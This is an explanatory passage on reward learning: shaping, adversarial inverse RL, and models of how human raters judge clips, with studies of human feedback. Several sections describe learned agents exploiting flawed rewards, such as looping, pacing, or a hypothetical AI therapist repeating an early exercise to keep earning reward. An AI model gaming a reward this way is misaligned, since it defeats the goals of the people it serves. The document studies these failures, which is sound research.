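Redistribution causes a different problem, the one in the example of the repaired door. Theorem 4.2 in the paper by Skalse and colleagues shows that a reward can match the true one on average under the old dynamics and have any average under the new dynamics wherever they differ from the old ones. For each such state and action, the rewards for the possible next states have to satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so a solution always exists. Demonstrations that depend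 on the reward only through Q\* can't rule out such a reward.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent trying to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the two diagonals on that side. The other directions work the same way. Suppose the reward is −1 for a straight move right, 1 for a straight move left, 2 for a diagonal move to the right and −2 for a diagonal move to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 and trying to go left gives −1. If the grid is not slippery, the agent always moves straight, so the same reward favors going left.

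They prove that such reversals exist however little the dynamics change, even if they change in only one state, but the rewards have to become extreme. If the agent slips only 1% of the time and the intended move has a reward of −1, the slip needs a reward of about 199 for the average to be 1. A fitted model is unlikely to contain such a reward by accident. Shaping attached to the wrong button seems the more realistic danger because it doesn't require extreme rewards.

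Changing the discount factor causes a similar failure because it leaves the per-visit bonus described earlier. Demonstrations fit every potential equally well, so they don't limit the size of that bonus.

Data from several environments can remove some of this ambiguity. People who used the lobby before and after the rewiring would press different buttons, which would rule out the reward attached to the first button. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer, even if they don't identify the reward completely. Restricting what the reward can depend on also helps. If it can't depend on the next state, redistribution is impossible, and if it can't depend on the action either, most shaping is impossible too.

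### Learning the shaping separately

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea. It gives shaping a place of its own, by scoring each move with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g should learn the goal, while h absorbs the shaping. A discriminator tries to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and estimates the chance that a move is the expert's as

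D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is now the agent's own probability of choosing that action. The agent trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), and so learns to pass for the expert. Once it succeeds, D is one half everywhere. That forces f to equal the log of the expert's action probability, which is the expert's advantage under the method's assumptions.

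If f were a single unrestricted function of state and action, the learned reward would be this advantage, with the shaping included. Splitting f into g and h makes it possible to remove the shaping. In a deterministic environment where the true reward r depends only on the current state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). So g can match r and h can match V, each up to a constant, and the engineer can then discard h and keep g.

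This answer is the only one only if all the states are linked, directly or through a chain of links. Two states are linked if some state s can lead to either of them in one step. Any potential left over in g must then be the same for both, because otherwise g would have to depend on the action. When chains connect all the states, the leftover potential is the same everywhere.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on small random environments with 16 states. The version with g(s) recovered the true reward and found the best policy under new dynamics. A version whose reward also depended on the action recovered a shaped advantage and did only slightly better than acting at random under new dynamics. When the researchers moved a wall in a maze after learning the reward, only the version with g(s) reached the goal consistently.

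They also trained a four-legged simulated robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Training on the reward g(s) gave a score of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing an imitation policy from the intact robot. When nothing changed, the restriction lowered the score on one standard running task, from 1,840 for the unrestricted version to 892 for the version with g(s).

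Even when a theorem guarantees the reward up to a constant, someone still has to set that constant if episodes can end, because the wrong one can keep the agent away from the goal.

Other researchers have reported poor results with the method and questioned its theory. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a counterexample to the linking condition. A middle state leads to itself and to two outer states with probability one third each, and each outer state leads only to itself. All three are linked, but the authors argue that a varying potential can remain in g. They propose a different condition,

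rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In the counterexample the rank is 1, when it should be 2.

This condition has its own problem, because P averages over the expert's actions and can be identical whether the expert chooses the outcome or gets it at random. If the person in the middle state chooses among three doors, the choices show how the three states compare, and the original argument works. The choices show nothing if a single action opens a random door. Neither the linking condition nor the rank condition is enough when outcomes are random, since an environment can satisfy both even if every action has the same random effect, which makes demonstrations useless.

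Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rank condition holds with high probability when there are many states, and therefore attribute poor transfer to the training algorithm. Their main analysis draws the transition probabilities at random, with every distribution over next states equally likely, though it also covers cases with some known obstacles. Real environments are much more structured. For example, a robot can usually move only to neighbouring places. Two separate end states are enough to break the condition, because each adds a row of zeros to P − I.

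The training algorithm may still be part of the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues calculated that when the agent trains with soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for acting randomly, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the policy in the original environment. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization, which in its standard form maximizes reward alone, and using soft actor-critic only to train the agent in the new environment.

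### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Skalse and Abate also studied what happens if people don't behave as the learner assumes. They call a model of the demonstrator robust to a particular error if the learner still infers a reward equivalent to the true one.

A reward learner that assumes perfect demonstrations is not robust to any error in that assumption. One that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the optimal policies if the demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. But it ranks all policies correctly only if its sole mistake is the value of β, which sets how strongly the demonstrator is assumed to favor better actions.

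None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, however small the error. This is a problem because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people don't discount by a fixed factor. Like the transfer results, this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how large the resulting error would be for a typical person and a typical learner.

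Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead a model to learn the wrong reward, and shaping makes these errors harder to notice. Skalse and Abate's proof adds the same large shaping to two tiny rewards that are exact opposites. In the three-state example, suppose the goal is worth 0.01 and Φ(M) = 0.6. Entering the goal then has a shaped reward of −0.59. If the goal were worth −0.01, it would be −0.61. The two shaped rewards differ only on this move, by about 3% of the size of the shaping, so a noisily rational person would behave almost identically under both. But an agent trained on the first reward goes to the goal, while one trained on the second loops forever to avoid it.

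## Theory of how expected future reward enters a learned reward

Even with plentiful comparisons, a learned reward is free of shaping only if raters judge clips by the reward collected inside them. If raters also count what they expect to happen after a clip ends, those expectations end up in the fitted reward, because the fitting formula has no separate term for them. The harm depends on how expectations enter raters' choices and on what kind of function the engineer fits.

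### Three models of human choice

Each model below scores clips and predicts the choice between two clips by applying the logistic function to the difference between their scores. Suppose a clip passes through states s₀ to s_T and collects rewards r₀ to r_{T−1}.

| Model | Score of the clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} |
| Regret | A\*(s₀, a₀) + … + A\*(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) |
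| Bootstrapped return | r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} + V(s_T) |

Regret is the negative of the second score, or the total amount by which the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* because partial return ignores how good the clip's first and last states are. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argued for bootstrapped return, in which V(s_T) is the person's own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward still to come when the clip ends.

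To see how much the models can differ, suppose the robot's owners want it to dock as soon as possible. Each step gives a reward of −1, docking ends the run, and future rewards are not discounted, so the optimal value of a state is minus the number of steps from there to the charger. In clip A, the robot starts ten steps from the charger and takes two steps toward it. In clip B, it starts three steps from the charger and takes two steps away from it.

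| Model | Score of clip A (10 steps away to 8) | Score of clip B (3 steps away to 5) | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | −4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −7 | 5% |

People choose A under the regret model because the robot acts optimally in it, but they choose B under bootstrapped return because it leaves the robot closer to the charger. If both clips had started five steps away, both models would have predicted A, with A and B scoring 0 and −4 under regret and −5 and −9 under bootstrapped return.

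This agreement holds whenever the clips start in the same state, the person's value estimates are right and actions have certain outcomes. In that case the values of the intermediate states cancel in the sum of advantages, which leaves

r₀ + … + r_{T−1} + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀)

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the change in expected return. It is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, so two clips that start in the same state have the same value subtracted.

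If outcomes are random, a person can judge either the decision or the result. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with an excellent result. Under the regret model, the purchase is a mistake whether or not the ticket wins, while the change in expected return increases with the winnings. Knox and colleagues (2022) suspected that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do.

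The regret model also requires the rater to know how the environment works and what the best policy would do in it. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a variant of bootstrapped return that requires less knowledge. Their rater estimates the future reward of the policy shown in the clip, not of the best policy, and can do so by watching how the agent behaves. A clip that ends one step from the charger would then score well only if this robot usually completes the last step. If people judge this way, comparisons collected early in training reflect the expected future reward of a less capable agent than the one that later trains on them. The paper's robot experiments used simulated choices based on the reward the agent actually received after each clip, so they don't show whether people follow the model.

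### If choices follow regret

The standard method looks for a function g whose sums over clips explain people's choices. The engineer calls g the reward, but the method only requires that g fit the choices. The true reward fits if people choose by partial return, but the optimal advantage fits if they choose by regret, because regret is also a sum over steps. Knox and colleagues therefore claim that engineers can mistake optimal advantage for reward.

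With the exact A\*, this mistake does not change the best policy. If outcomes are certain, writing out the definition gives

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) = r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

When outcomes are deterministic, the optimal advantage A\* is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V\*. The potential is zero wherever a run ends, since no reward follows. If outcomes are random, A\* contains the average of V\* over next states. This is the same shaping combined with redistribution, so the ranking of policies is still unchanged.

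Knox and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't use shaping. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and no action has a positive advantage. So no policy can get a total reward above 0, and a policy that always takes a best action gets exactly 0. This holds for any discount factor, so an exact advantage avoids the problem of two discount factors described earlier.

Some of this holds even if raters don't know the best policy. Marklund and Van Roy show that the advantage relative to any fixed policy also ranks policies correctly, because it amounts to shaping with that policy's values as the potential. This version isn't protected against a changed discount factor, since the best action in a state may have a positive advantage.

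Raters do have to be right about how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wrongly believes that a grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. This person considers moving left from the leftmost cell the best decision, with an advantage of 0, and gives every other move there a negative advantage. In the real grid, moving left there only bumps the robot into a wall. If the robot trains on those advantages, it can earn a total of 0 by pushing against the wall forever. No policy can earn more, so the robot never looks for the treasure.

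A fitted function also only approximates A\*, and the undetermined per-step constant may leave the value of the best action in a state slightly above or below 0. The agent may then avoid ending a run or end it too soon, as Knox and colleagues found in small grid worlds. They suggest including clips that continue after a run has ended, with a true reward of zero on every extra step, because these steps give the fit a known value to compare against. They advise against shifting the function so that its maximum in each state is 0. That would be correct if people chose by regret, but it could change the best policy if they chose by partial return.

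### If value is learned as reward

Marklund and colleagues start from bootstrapped return and a simpler kind of reward function, one that depends only on the state. Suppose raters compare two single moves from the same state s₀, one ending in s₁ and the other in s₂. The reward at s₀ is the same in both clips and cancels, so people choose according to V(s₁) − V(s₂). In the fitted formula r̂(s₀) cancels too, leaving r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂). A perfect fit therefore requires

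r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂) = V(s₁) − V(s₂)

If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. A state's true reward then affects its learned reward only through V. The proof works for any V, including one based on mistaken beliefs, but it requires the fitted sum to include the reward of the clip's last state. Otherwise, only r̂(s₀) would remain on each side, and the formula would predict a tie for every pair.

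Full conflation of this kind is one end of a scale. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0 and at most 1.

The example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. Their true rewards are 0, −1 and M, where M is large. The agent can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains there. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, and moving from it always leads to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state. The run never ends, and the agent's task is to maximize its average reward per step.

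With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. The worst it can do is stay at the instrumental goal, earning −1 per step.

Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is 1 instead of −1. The intended cycle then earns (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent trained on this reward therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, where its true reward is −1 per step. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for that state has the same effect, even though the terminal goal is worth 20.

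Full conflation makes the gap much larger. In an endless run, the value of a state measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from starting there than from starting in another state. If the common state has value 0, the instrumental goal has value 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. When these values are used as rewards, the instrumental goal is worth almost as much as the terminal goal, and the agent can collect 18.63 on every step by staying at the instrumental goal. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a degree of conflation of about 6% is enough to keep the agent there.

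Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough. With full conflation the agent gets stuck whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/100 the threshold is about 1.01. The agent loses 1 unit of reward in reaching the terminal goal, so the goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, and the agent gets stuck for nearly every such M. The threshold depends heavily on the delay in the common state. If ε is 0.95, the threshold rises to about 29, and an agent with M = 20 follows the intended cycle even under full conflation.

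The example has two features that Marklund and colleagues expect to cause trouble elsewhere:

- Some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and are easy to visit often, but their reward is well below average.

One of their examples is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for gradually longer. If a system learned its reward from choices between therapists' transcripts, it might assign reward to these first exercises because they lead to recovery. A recovered patient leaves, which ends the reward, so the system could earn more by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. They also point to an agent in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that stayed at the top of a ladder.

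These cases resemble the three-state example, but the theorems cover only that example. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipated reward to influence it heavily. That seems reasonable, but without an exact mixture, β has no clear meaning, so nobody can measure it for a real reward model and compare it with a threshold such as 6%.

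### What comparisons from the same state leave open

Both results assume that people include expected future reward in their judgments and that the engineer assumes they don't. In one result the best policy is still optimal under the learned reward, but in the other the agent can end up with the worst policy. A short derivation, which appears in neither paper, shows how both results can be right.

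Let the engineer fit a function g(s, s′) that depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. The true reward depends on the state it leaves. People again compare single moves from the same state by bootstrapped return. Their choices fix the differences between moves out of s, but nothing else, so every perfect fit has the form

g(s, s′) = r(s) + V(s′) + c(s)

where c(s) can be any number, chosen separately for each starting state. It appears in both clips of every pair and always cancels.

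If c(s) = −V(s), the result is r(s) + V(s′) − V(s). This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, which is harmless for an agent that doesn't discount, as long as the potential meets the usual condition at the end of a run. If c(s) = −r(s), the result is V(s′), the value of the next state. Here are three choices of c(s) in the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100.

| | c(s) = 0 | c(s) = −V(s) | c(s) = −r(s) |
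|---|---|---|---|
| Common state to common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common state to instrumental goal | 18.63 | 18.63 | 18.63 |
| Staying at instrumental goal | 17.63 | −1 | 18.63 |
| Instrumental goal to terminal goal | 18.81 | 0.19 | 19.81 |
| Terminal goal to common state | 20 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Average per step, intended cycle | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Average per step, staying at instrumental goal | 17.63 | −1 | 18.63 |

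All three columns imply the same choices. For example, from the instrumental goal, moving on is worth 1.19 more than staying in every column. But only the middle column gives the agent a reason to keep moving, because there the agent loses a state's value when it leaves and so gains nothing by standing still.

A reward that depends only on the state can't include a different c(s) for each starting state, so it can only fit these comparisons as value plus a constant, which is the harmful case. When outcomes are certain, the optimal advantage corresponds to c(s) = −V\*(s), which is the harmless case. The two results therefore differ largely in which function is fitted and how the fit determines c(s). The two bonuses that fitted the robot's raters equally well also differed only by a c(s) of a quarter of a point, and only one made the robot pace.

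With a more flexible function, these comparisons do not determine c(s), but an incidental feature of training could. Many training methods include a small penalty on large outputs. If g is a table with one entry per move, such a penalty makes the entries for the moves out of each state average zero. In the example, remaining in the common state would then have a reward of −9.31, and staying at the instrumental goal would have a reward of −0.59. The intended cycle spends most of its time in the common state and averages about −8.9 per step, so the agent again prefers to stay at the instrumental goal. A neural network would share information between similar states, and it is hard to predict in general which c(s) would result.

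Longer clips help a function of this kind. Suppose raters also compare two-step clips that begin at the same start but may pass through different intermediate states. For each intermediate state s₁, the fitted sum contains V(s₁) + c(s₁), but people's scores contain no such term. The fit can be perfect only if V + c is the same for all states that can follow a given start. If these groups of states overlap enough to connect every state, c(s) must equal −V(s) plus a constant. A function of states alone cannot subtract the value back out, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to learn some mixture of reward and value from longer clips.

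Comparisons between clips with different starting states also determine c(s), but its value depends on how people judge the clips. If they judge by the change in expected return, they already subtract the value of the starting state, so c(s) = −V(s). If they judge by bootstrapped return, comparing single moves makes c(s) the same for every state. The first column of the table shows this second case, where staying at the instrumental goal earns 17.63 per step. A rater who rewards the robot for getting nearer to its charger is therefore much less dangerous than one who rewards it for being near, and collecting more such comparisons from the second rater would only make the harmful reward more certain.

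An engineer who doesn't know which type of rater they have could show only pairs of clips that start in the same state and vary the length from pair to pair. This isn't always possible because some environments can't return an agent to a chosen state, which is partly why Assmus and colleagues designed their method for clips with different starts.

### Fitting goals and beliefs separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions together to explain people's choices. The formula sums a reward r(s, a) over the clip and adds a value V(s), the future reward people expect, for the last state only. After training, the engineer keeps r and discards V. Fu and colleagues' method for learning from demonstrations also fits a separate shaping function, but applies it at every step.

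This can work because some comparisons isolate each function. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels, so any preference between them must come from the reward within the clips. If two clips contain the same reward but end in different states, the preference comes from the difference in V between those states.

The proof assumes that some reward function expresses what the person wants over the long run, and that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue and prefers the one whose continuation they would rather have. All the continuations must come from one imagined policy and one imagined set of dynamics, and the starting state must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V explains all the person's choices, and in every such pair r expresses the person's real goals. The imagined dynamics can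 be completely wrong, since they change r only by a constant. That constant has no effect in the endless runs the theorem covers but, as shown earlier, can matter when an agent can choose to end a run.

The method was tested on a grid of 25 cells with simulated raters who only wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One rater had correct beliefs about the walls. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so it valued all four corners highly. The two raters made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need between 12 and 21 hours to make that many comparisons.

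Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first rater's values by 2, 4 or 8, because expectations then dominated the choices, so the choices carried less information about the reward. Showing only pairs of clips that end in the same state removed most of this problem. But this requires control over where clips end, and in a large environment two clips may rarely end in exactly the same state.

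The analysis also shows what happens when the engineer assumes one model and people follow another. The results in the table assume unlimited data and an agent that knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Engineer assumes partial return | Engineer assumes regret | Engineer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Correct goals | Can fail | Correct goals |
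| Regret, correct beliefs | Correct goals | Correct goals | Correct goals |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Bootstrapped return | Can fail | Can fail | Correct goals |

Bootstrapped return does well in the first row because it includes partial return as a special case, with V equal to zero everywhere. Assuming regret can fail in that row. Suppose that staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward, while leaving gives zero reward but leads to a bad state where every step gives a reward of -1. Raters who count only the reward inside one-step clips will prefer the clip in which the agent leaves. An engineer who assumes that the raters are judging by regret will wrongly conclude that leaving is the better decision.

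In the last row, the reward that partial return produces depends on which pairs the raters see. Suppose one clip contains an action with a true reward of 0 and ends in a state with value 1, while another contains an action with a true reward of 0.5 and ends in a state with value −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so raters choose the first clip about 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough, the fitted reward ranks the actions in the wrong order, even when the raters' expectations are perfectly accurate.

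No method in the table handles raters who judge decisions by regret and are wrong about the environment. Their error affects how they judge every step of the clip, so a single value at the end can't account for it. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state to the formula, which would cover people who judge by how much the situation improves. This could make a real difference for raters with mistaken beliefs, provided they judge the outcome they see in the clip. The person who thinks the grid wraps around would then give the robot no credit for bumping into the wall, because the robot ends the step where it began.

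## Studies of how people give feedback

The harm done by expectations in a learned reward depends on how people judge behaviour. In some experiments on this, people reward and punish an agent while it acts. In others, people choose between clips, and researchers test which formula best predicts their choices.

### Rewards given while the agent acts

When Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot, the trainers used the reward signal both to comment on what it had done and to steer it toward what they wanted next. A standard learner treats a reward meant to guide its next action as feedback on its last one. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, point out that a person can foresee the delayed outcome of a behaviour and give feedback on it immediately, so the reward already includes an estimate of value.

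People also tend to give more reward than punishment, even when the learner performs badly. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that 16 of 18 trainers in one of Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments gave more rewards than punishments early on, when the robot generally performed worst. In Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, with Tetris and with a car that has to rock its way up a hill, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total, including eight who were training Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

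Those experiments used a method called TAMER. A person watches the agent and sends rewards and punishments, and TAMER fits a model that predicts this feedback for each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It ignores later rewards, so its discount factor is 0.

Knox and Stone tested what happens without this short-sightedness by training new agents, with various discount factors, on the reward models of 19 people who had trained the car. All 19 agents got the worst possible score with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. The agents that never reached the hilltop usually collected more predicted human reward than those that did, and all five that the researchers watched were repeating a circuit.

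These 19 people had trained a short-sighted agent and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently, so in a second experiment people trained agents of each kind live. The task was a grid of 30 cells with a goal 19 moves from the start, and 42 people supplied usable data. Performance again fell as the discount factor rose. Trainers adapted, and most of those with the most far-sighted agents gave more punishment than reward, but 35 of the 42 fitted reward models still contained a loop of moves whose rewards had a positive total. Half of the people who gave mostly punishments created such a loop.

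Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the run. With 107 trainers, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 now had the highest rate of full success, although the differences from agents with lower discount factors were not significant. Since a constant bonus is harmless in a run that never ends, this suggests that much of the trouble came from trainers being generous overall, and less from their rewarding particular places too highly.

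The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. When the researchers blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, while none with a factor below 0.9 did. The short-sighted agents had learned which moves people liked, but apparently not the goal those moves were meant to reach.

This solution relied on an agent that could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per move, which isn't feasible in a large environment. Knox and Stone also tried an agent that mostly updated cells near its current position, and the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that generous rewards discourage exploration. Cells the agent has visited have positive values, while unvisited cells still have their initial value of 0, so the agent keeps returning to the ones it has visited.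 The trainer can't reward moves near the goal if the agent never gets there.

### Feedback as communication

Experiments with virtual dogs suggest that the loops are not simply oversights. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to teach dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Participants saw all 24 possible moves on a grid of nine tiles, each made by a different dog. They responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

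One six-step circuit goes up the path, back through the garden and onto the path again. The responses to those steps totaled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave the circuit a positive total. A dog that wanted only to maximize treats would get more by repeating the circuit than by going into the house.

The participants understood what dogs like. Ho, Cushman and colleagues report in a fuller 2019 analysis, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, that 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use a treat to tell the learner that an action was correct, and don't expect the learner to go looking for more treats. In a repeat with 80 people, half could use only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and half could use only praise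 and scolding. About nine in ten people in each group produced a positive loop. The bias persisted when people trained algorithms that actually learned from their feedback.

The 2019 analysis also found two common styles of teaching. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Their feedback resembles optimal advantage, except that a correct move earns praise instead of 0, and this extra praise gives the circuit a net positive reward. Another 16 rewarded steps along the path even when the dog was walking away from the house, so it could earn praise by pacing back and forth. This is much closer to rewarding the dog for being in a good place. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most of them probably understood the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first.

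In another experiment from 2015, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve, and on the last day it walked the circuit. The rewards that 24 of the people gave over the circuit still added up to a positive total, but their rewards for correct steps were smaller than on the third day. With a fixed reward function, the rewards for those steps would not shrink as the dog improved.

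*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) tested whether feedback depends on how the learner usually behaves. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds, each dog either walked straight through those cells, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table gives the average response to the dog's first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

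| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as advantage relative to the learner's current policy. This would also explain why rewards shrink as a learner improves, though trainers may simply get tired. The model doesn't fit the middle row well. A dog that always takes the detour is doing what it usually does, so the step should have an advantage of 0, yet people punished it. They seem to have considered both the dog's past behaviour and the best route.

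This complicates any reward model that pools feedback from different stages of training. Advantage relative to a single policy still ranks policies correctly, and so does an average over several policies if every move gets the same mix of early and late feedback. But an unskilled agent visits different states from a skilled one, so the mix varies and the shaping terms no longer cancel. MacGlashan and colleagues avoided the problem by using feedback to adjust the policy directly rather than as a reward to maximize, and taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours this way.

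### Choices between clips

Unlike dog trainers, who know that they are teaching, people comparing two clips may only be thinking about which is better. Knox and colleagues studied such comparisons in 2022 with a delivery game on a grid of 100 cells. Each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed this by a dollar. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. After practising the game, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The final dataset contained 1,812 choices from 50 people.

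The researchers scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57%. Regret therefore fits modestly better, but neither model predicts individual choices very well. Some of the remaining error comes from ties and inconsistent choices, which no model could predict.

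A more direct test used only pairs of clips whose total rewards differed by the same amount. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, measured by the optimal value of the last state minus that of the first, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return can't explain this because it ignores those values.

Both models led to near-optimal driving when they had about 180 or more choices to learn from. With between 18 and 90, the regret model succeeded more often. Knox and colleagues had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results, because without them it produced policies that were worse than moving at random.

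This doesn't establish that people judge by regret, because any rule that gives weight to where a clip ends might have beaten partial return. The test of the van's position combines the values of the first and last states, so it can't show whether people subtract the value of the first. A rater who does subtract it rewards the robot for getting nearer to its charger, not just for being near it. Each of the van's moves also had only one possible outcome, so the experiment couldn't separate good decisions from good luck.

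The researchers recruited paid novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them exactly what everything in a small simulated world was worth. They excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This is reasonable when testing a formula, but it removes many of the people with mistaken beliefs about the environment, who in theory cause the most difficulty. In real tasks, people are rarely told exactly what each outcome is worth, and experts might judge outcomes differently from novices.

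### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also try to get people to judge the way an algorithm assumes they do. Thomaz and Breazeal found that trainers were less likely to use the reward signal for encouragement when they had a separate button for it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of influencing how people make comparisons, mostly in the delivery game.

First, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all. Second, they taught people to calculate one of the scores. Third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making"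 to encourage them to judge by regret.

In the table, a shift is clear if p < 0.01 and slight if p < 0.05. The last column compares learned rewards with those from a control group, using the intended model for both.

| Method | People per group | Intended model | Shift in choices | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores displayed | 39 to 42 | Partial return | Clear | Better |
| Scores displayed | 42 to 43 | Regret | Clear | Better |
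| Training in the same game | 10 | Partial return | Clear | Worse |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Regret | Clear | Better |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Partial return | Clear | Better |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Regret | None | Better |
| New question | 9 | Partial return | Slight | Better |
| New question | 9 | Regret | Not significant | Better |
| New question, random outcomes | 10 | Change in expected return | Not significant | Better |
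| New question, random outcomes | 10 | Regret | Not significant | Mixed |

The third row shows that a better match between people and the formula doesn't guarantee a better reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to the fact that choices based on partial return don't fully determine the reward.

Regret training did not carry over to a new game, possibly because calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people in that experiment matched regret more closely than people trained in partial return matched partial return.

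The effects of a new question are hard to predict. In the version where tunnels sent the van to a random location, one group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant the question to encourage people to judge paths by change in expected return, but the only significant shift was toward regret.

Most of these groups were very small. The statistical tests compared individual answers, up to 500 per group in the training experiments, but ten people gave those answers, so one unusual rater could strongly affect the results. The two clips in each pair also started in the same state, which removes the difference between regret and bootstrapped return when outcomes are certain and people know the optimal values. The untrained groups' answers matched regret well, but this is therefore equally good evidence for bootstrapped return.

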